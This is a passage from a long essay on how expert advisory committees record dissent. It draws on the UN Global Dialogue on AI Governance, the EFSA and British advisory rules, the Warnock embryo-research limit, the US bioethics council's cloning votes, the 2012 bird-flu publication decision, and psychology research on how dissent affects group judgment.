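The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was responsible for turning findings into policy. A few days earlier, Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". Bengio described the Dialogue as the body with a political mandate to seek agreement among governments.

The General Assembly designed the Dialogue for discussion, with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a binding decision, so governments could call for red lines there but could not enact one. Resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue, like the panel, to non-military matters, so calls to prohibit autonomous weapons were outside its remit.

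The panel's July report did not help supporters of red lines either, since it gave delegates evidence but no draft prohibition to debate. The panel's September press release mentions that its reports inform the Dialogue, but it doesn't mention any red line agreed in Geneva. A press release is limited evidence of what happened at a meeting, but this one was about AI agents escaping control, so it would have been an obvious place to mention an agreed limit on them.

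The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, five months after the Global Call's deadline for an international agreement. It will have the panel's first full annual report as evidence.

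## What do votes and minority reports add?

A committee member who loses an argument over a prohibition can still put the disagreement on record. Lawmakers who read it later will know that somebody proposed a limit, and perhaps why. The adopted text still omits the limit, so a dissent preserves the argument for it without giving it the committee's authority. Committees in Britain and the United States disclosed their disagreements over embryo research, cloning and altered bird-flu viruses, and in each case the government's response depended on much more than the vote.

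### Five ways to disagree

| Form | What readers learn | What they may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vote | How many members took each side, and sometimes who | Their reasons |
| Attached dissent, or minority report | The losing side's argument in its own words | Whether other members privately agreed |
| Footnote | Which sentence or finding a member disputed | The full argument |
| Refusal to sign | That a member rejects the document as a whole | Which passages caused the refusal |
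| Resignation | That a member no longer wants to work with the body or its sponsor | Whether the text or the process was to blame |

Members can combine these forms. Axon's ethics board recorded a vote on Taser drones, and most of its members later resigned with a joint statement. A resignation usually attracts the most attention, but a member who resigns has no say in the next draft.

In 2005, only five of the ten members of a British parliamentary committee signed its report on reproductive technology, according to *UK committee split over reproductive technology report*. The other five called the report unbalanced and too dismissive of public opinion, and the committee published a second document setting out the dispute. Without the second document, readers would have known that half the committee objected, but not that the objectors thought the report went too far in removing regulation.

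### The British and European rules

The British government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) applies to committees that advise on subjects from food to road safety. It is guidance, though the government expects committees to follow it where they can. Committees should aim for consensus but "should not seek unanimity at the risk of failing to recognise different views". If members cannot agree, the record should include the majority and minority positions, the reasons for each and any remaining uncertainty. The chair must also make sure communications with the government department reflect any serious disagreement.

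A British committee need not name dissenting members unless they ask, and its minutes normally don't attribute remarks. Once the committee has settled its position, members are supposed to back it and avoid undermining the committee's authority.

Under the code, the secretariat should also keep a history of the drafts with the minutes when members negotiate a text over several meetings. This history is useful for tracing any softening of the text, but the secretariat keeps it in its own records, so an outsider may have to ask for it.

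The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food for the EU, has stricter rules. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires its scientific panels to decide by a majority of their members and to record minority opinions. Under EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2019), two thirds of a panel must attend, and everyone present votes for or against the draft. A panel of 21 therefore needs at least 14 members present and 11 votes in favour. If only 14 attend, four objectors can block the opinion.

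An EFSA dissenter must set out their argument in writing, identify the disputed passage, and present the text at or before the meeting where the panel votes. The panel must discuss it, and EFSA publishes it under the dissenter's name as part of the opinion. All other individual views stay confidential. EFSA's *Minor updates to MB decision concerning the establishment and operations* (2021) proposed no change to the article on minority opinions when EFSA amended its procedures that year. The European Commission's *2008/721/EC* (2008) also requires minority opinions from the Commission's own scientific committees to carry the dissenters' names.

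Anonymity protects a scientist whose employer or funder might resent the dissent. On an AI committee with company members, it would also hide dissenters' affiliations, which readers need to know to judge an objection. For example, they would read an objection to a ban on facial recognition differently if it came from an employee of a company that sells the technology rather than from a civil liberties lawyer.

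### How often do members dissent?

Figures are scarce, but one EFSA panel went years without a minority opinion. The panel judges companies' health claims about their food, and had assessed more than a thousand by early 2011. NutraIngredients' *Health claims chief* (2011) reported that Juliane Kleiner, who headed the EFSA unit responsible for the panel, said every opinion had passed by consensus. She was answering the food company Danone, which had asked EFSA to publish any dissent. A company whose claim the panel rejected could cite a dissenting expert to dispute the decision.

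A simple calculation suggests that agreement among members does not fully explain this record. Suppose a panel of 20 issues 200 opinions, and each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disagreeing with an opinion strongly enough to dissent. If members decide independently, the chance of no dissents across all 200 opinions is about 2 percent. In practice, members talk to each other and may settle their differences by changing the draft. Some probably also decide that a minor objection is not worth writing up.

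In 2016, Jean-Michel Wal, a member of EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms, issued a minority opinion objecting to gaps in the data on a Syngenta maize. AgroPages' *EFSA GMO Panel member warns of health risks from Syngenta GM maize* repeats a newsletter's report that a second member had planned to join him but backed down. According to the newsletter, even one dissent would cause turmoil, because governments and campaigners opposed to genetically modified crops could cite an EFSA expert. The second member's reasons are unknown, but the prospect of such turmoil could deter a hesitant scientist from dissenting.

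### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian. They disagreed about whether anyone should experiment on human embryos at all.

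The majority recommended allowing research under licence until the fourteenth day after fertilisation and forbidding it afterwards. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, traces the basis for the limit to a meeting on 9 November 1983, where the members chose the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about 15 days. An embryo can split into twins until then, so the streak is a plausible sign that a single individual has begun to develop. *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, an Arizona State University summary that shares the report's title, stresses another reason, that the beginnings of a nervous system become visible after 14 days. The committee acknowledged that development is continuous but wanted a precise limit, and deliberately chose a cautious one.

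The committee published three dissents with its 1984 report. One concerned surrogacy. In the second, three members opposed all research on embryos. In the third, four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but objected to creating embryos for research. If everyone else agreed with the recommendations, members supported embryo research by 13 to 3 but the creation of embryos for research by only 9 to 7. Without the dissents, the two recommendations would have appeared to have equal support.

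Under a consensus rule, the three members who opposed all embryo research could have blocked the 14-day limit as too permissive. The committee might then have made no recommendation on such research, and it would have remained legal at any stage because Britain had no law against it.

According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, the government welcomed the report in July 1984, and a minister told the House of Commons in November that comments on it had shown "wide differences of view". In February 1985, members of Parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, siding with the three dissenters against a majority of the committee. The bill later ran out of parliamentary time.

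*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) attributes the later reversal to scientists, who presented an increasingly united front while their religious opponents became divided. The government eventually drafted two alternative clauses, one permitting research and one banning it, and let Parliament choose. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research. The resulting Act made the 14-day limit law and allowed scientists to create embryos for research, despite the seven members' objections.

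The dissents may have helped to keep a complete ban under consideration, but churches, campaigners and many politicians would have demanded one anyway. The published split did not stop the majority's limit from becoming law.

For a quarter of a century the limit hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. In 2016 two teams reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days. Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* describes the calls for an extension that followed, from people who hoped that studying older embryos would help explain miscarriage and infertility. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of forbidden activities and proposed case-by-case review instead. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed a limit of 28 days.

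None of these bodies could change the British limit, since that requires a vote in Parliament. A professional society can revise its guidelines at a meeting, but a scientist who wants to change a statute has to persuade people in public. Because the limit is a specific number, 14, any relaxation would also be easy to see, whereas a committee could gradually interpret a rule against "excessive" experiments more loosely without changing its wording.

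### Two votes on cloning

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, had to consider cloning human embryos both to produce children and to obtain cells for medical research, which would destroy the embryos. In July 2002 the council published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, with the positions of 17 of its 18 members. The remaining member had missed most meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*.

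All 17 members wanted to ban cloning to produce children. On research cloning alone, seven would have permitted it with regulation, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted a permanent ban. When they then chose between two complete policies, ten supported a four-year moratorium on research cloning and seven supported allowing it with regulation.

Judging by the numbers, the seven members who wanted a permanent ban joined the three who wanted a moratorium. If each member preferred the policy closest to their own view, the moratorium would have won ten to seven in a direct vote against either a permanent ban or regulated research. It won although only three members had it as their first choice. Majority voting can therefore soften a prohibition too, but the council published both sets of figures, so readers could see how many members had wanted something stronger.

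The majority argued that four years would give scientists time to learn from animal studies whether cloned embryos offered unique benefits, and give the country time for a proper debate. Opponents of research cloning could treat the moratorium as a first step towards a ban, but they took a risk, because it would lapse if Congress did nothing.

The minority replied that animal experiments could never supply the knowledge of human disease that researchers needed. They proposed licences, protection for women who donated eggs, and a time limit on growing cloned embryos. They suggested 14 days or the formation of the primitive streak, the limit Warnock's committee had chosen. A member's statement published by the President's Council on Bioethics also called a moratorium imposed to wait for better information "logically flawed", since it would stop the research that could provide it.

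Each side set out its proposal at length under similar headings, and the council listed each proposal's supporters by name. The council said it preferred this to a "spurious consensus", according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002). A legislator who wanted regulated research could start from the minority's detailed policy rather than from a list of objections to the majority's.

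Congress adopted neither proposal. The House of Representatives had already passed a ban on all human cloning, which Bush favoured. Progress Educational Trust's *US panel recommends therapeutic cloning moratorium* reported that this bill had stalled in the Senate, as had a rival that would have banned only the cloning of children. In Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the council's executive director noted that its proposals fell between the two main positions in Congress. They offered a compromise, but Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reported that the White House repeated its call for the Senate to ban all human cloning.

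Even the ban on cloning to produce children, which the council supported unanimously, did not become federal law. The council had explained why this might happen. Opponents of research cloning would not accept a law that banned only cloning to produce children, and supporters of research cloning would not accept one that banned both. Although the ban on cloning to produce children had almost universal support, it failed because lawmakers could not separate it from a ban on research cloning, which divided them.

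Dissent may also have led to a member's removal. In February 2004 the White House ended the appointment of Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who had supported the minority's proposal and criticised the council's later work. She believed her views were the reason, but the council's chairman, Leon Kass, denied that politics was involved. Whatever the reason, members of other committees could see that a named dissenter had lost her seat.

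### The bird-flu reversal

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on research that could help someone cause an epidemic. In 2011 it reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

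That December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them would still get access. On the five-step scale, this was a prohibition with exceptions, though it was only advice.

On 30 March 2012, after two days of meetings on revised versions of the papers, the board reversed itself. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

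The majority had several reasons. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, which made it seem less dangerous than early accounts had suggested. Members also heard that the details could help health agencies recognise threatening mutations in wild viruses. Officials had found no workable way to share the details only with approved people, so the exception in the December advice might have been useless. The government had also just issued a new policy for overseeing such research. The six dissenters still thought the risk from Fouchier's paper was too high, but they had accepted publication of Kawaoka's, which suggests they did not oppose publication in general.

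The government accepted the majority's advice in April, and both papers appeared within three months. The six votes against did not delay or restrict publication.

One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter, which soon leaked, that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted, and that the board had heard too little from experts without a stake in the research. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the meeting, rejected the accusation. Osterholm had just lost the vote, so his account needs some caution. But a vote count cannot reveal the problem he raised, that members may have heard a one-sided briefing before voting.

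In October 2014, safety lapses at federal laboratories prompted the US government to stop new funding for work that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later. There is little sign that the 2012 dissent helped prompt the restriction.

### Does dissent improve a group's judgment?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth spent decades testing how dissent affects the people who hear it. In an experiment with Julianne Kwan, published in 1987, participants saw strings of letters such as "tDOGe" and named the first three-letter word they noticed. Most named "dog". The researchers then told some participants that three of the four people in their group had first noticed the word spelled backwards, "god", and told others that only one had.

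Afterwards everyone had to find as many words as possible in new strings of letters. People who thought the majority read backwards tended to copy that method. Those who had heard that only one person read backwards searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words. Nemeth concluded that a minority view can make people think more widely even if they don't adopt it.

Committees sometimes try to get this benefit by asking someone to play devil's advocate. In 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues compared such role-players with sincere dissenters and found that sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking. A chair may therefore get more from inviting a member who believes in a red line than from assigning someone to argue for it.

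In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested group decisions more directly. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates, and divided the information so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose correctly more often than groups that began in agreement. This was true even when no member initially favored the right candidate, because disagreement led the groups to discuss the evidence more thoroughly.

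Studies of real teams are less encouraging. In 2003, Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. A larger analysis of 116 studies, by Frank de Wit and colleagues in 2012, found no overall harm. Disagreement was more likely to go with good performance when it did not turn into personal conflict. In such studies, poor performance may also cause the disagreement.

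In Schulz-Hardt's experiment, one job candidate was the correct choice. Whether governments should forbid citizen scoring depends partly on values, so no researcher can mark a committee's answer right or wrong. The experiments are more relevant to the factual questions behind a ban, such as how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people.

The benefit also depends on timing, because a dissent can improve a decision only if members hear it before they decide. EFSA's procedure allows for this by making the panel discuss a minority opinion before it votes. A dissent that members first read in the published report can still inform the public.

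### Does published disagreement cost influence?

A committee that wants governments to act has some reason to hide its divisions. In a 2020 review of research on how people respond to scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that news of disagreement among experts usually had negative effects, such as reducing trust or belief in the findings. Technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, more often had no effect or a positive one. The finding on disagreement fits the evidence Dang cited on environmental policy.

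Most of these experiments measure people's reactions to a short message. Few test how people react when they first hear that the experts agree and later learn that the experts did not, as happened with the HLEG.

Officials may also react differently from the public, because they can read the details and may need options. There was no simple link between unity and influence across the three committees. Parliament enacted Warnock's divided recommendation, while Congress did not enact the cloning ban that all 17 members of the bioethics council supported. The US government followed the biosecurity board's unanimous advice in 2011 and its divided advice a few months later.

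### Why members keep quiet

The HLEG's members could all have written dissents, but none did. Several ordinary reasons can explain this kind of silence.

Members need time to write a minority report. If a chair circulates the final wording the night before the vote, a member may have time to object to a sentence but not to write the argued text that EFSA requires.

Loyalty can also discourage dissent. People who have worked together for months may not want to embarrass a chair they respect, and under the British code, members are expected to support the committee's position afterwards. Those who hope for another appointment also have a selfish reason to be agreeable.

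Other members may fear that dissenting would undermine a document they mostly support. Someone who wants a ban on mass surveillance, for example, may think a published dissent would help opponents dismiss the whole text, including its useful safeguards. Finally, a member who gave up one prohibition in return for a stronger rule elsewhere may be satisfied with the bargain and have no reason to dissent.

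When no dissent is published, readers cannot tell which of these motives explains its absence. The bioethics council avoided part of this problem by reporting a position for every participating member, including those who had little to add. The public could learn that seven members would have banned research cloning permanently without anyone having to volunteer as a dissenter or write a separate essay.
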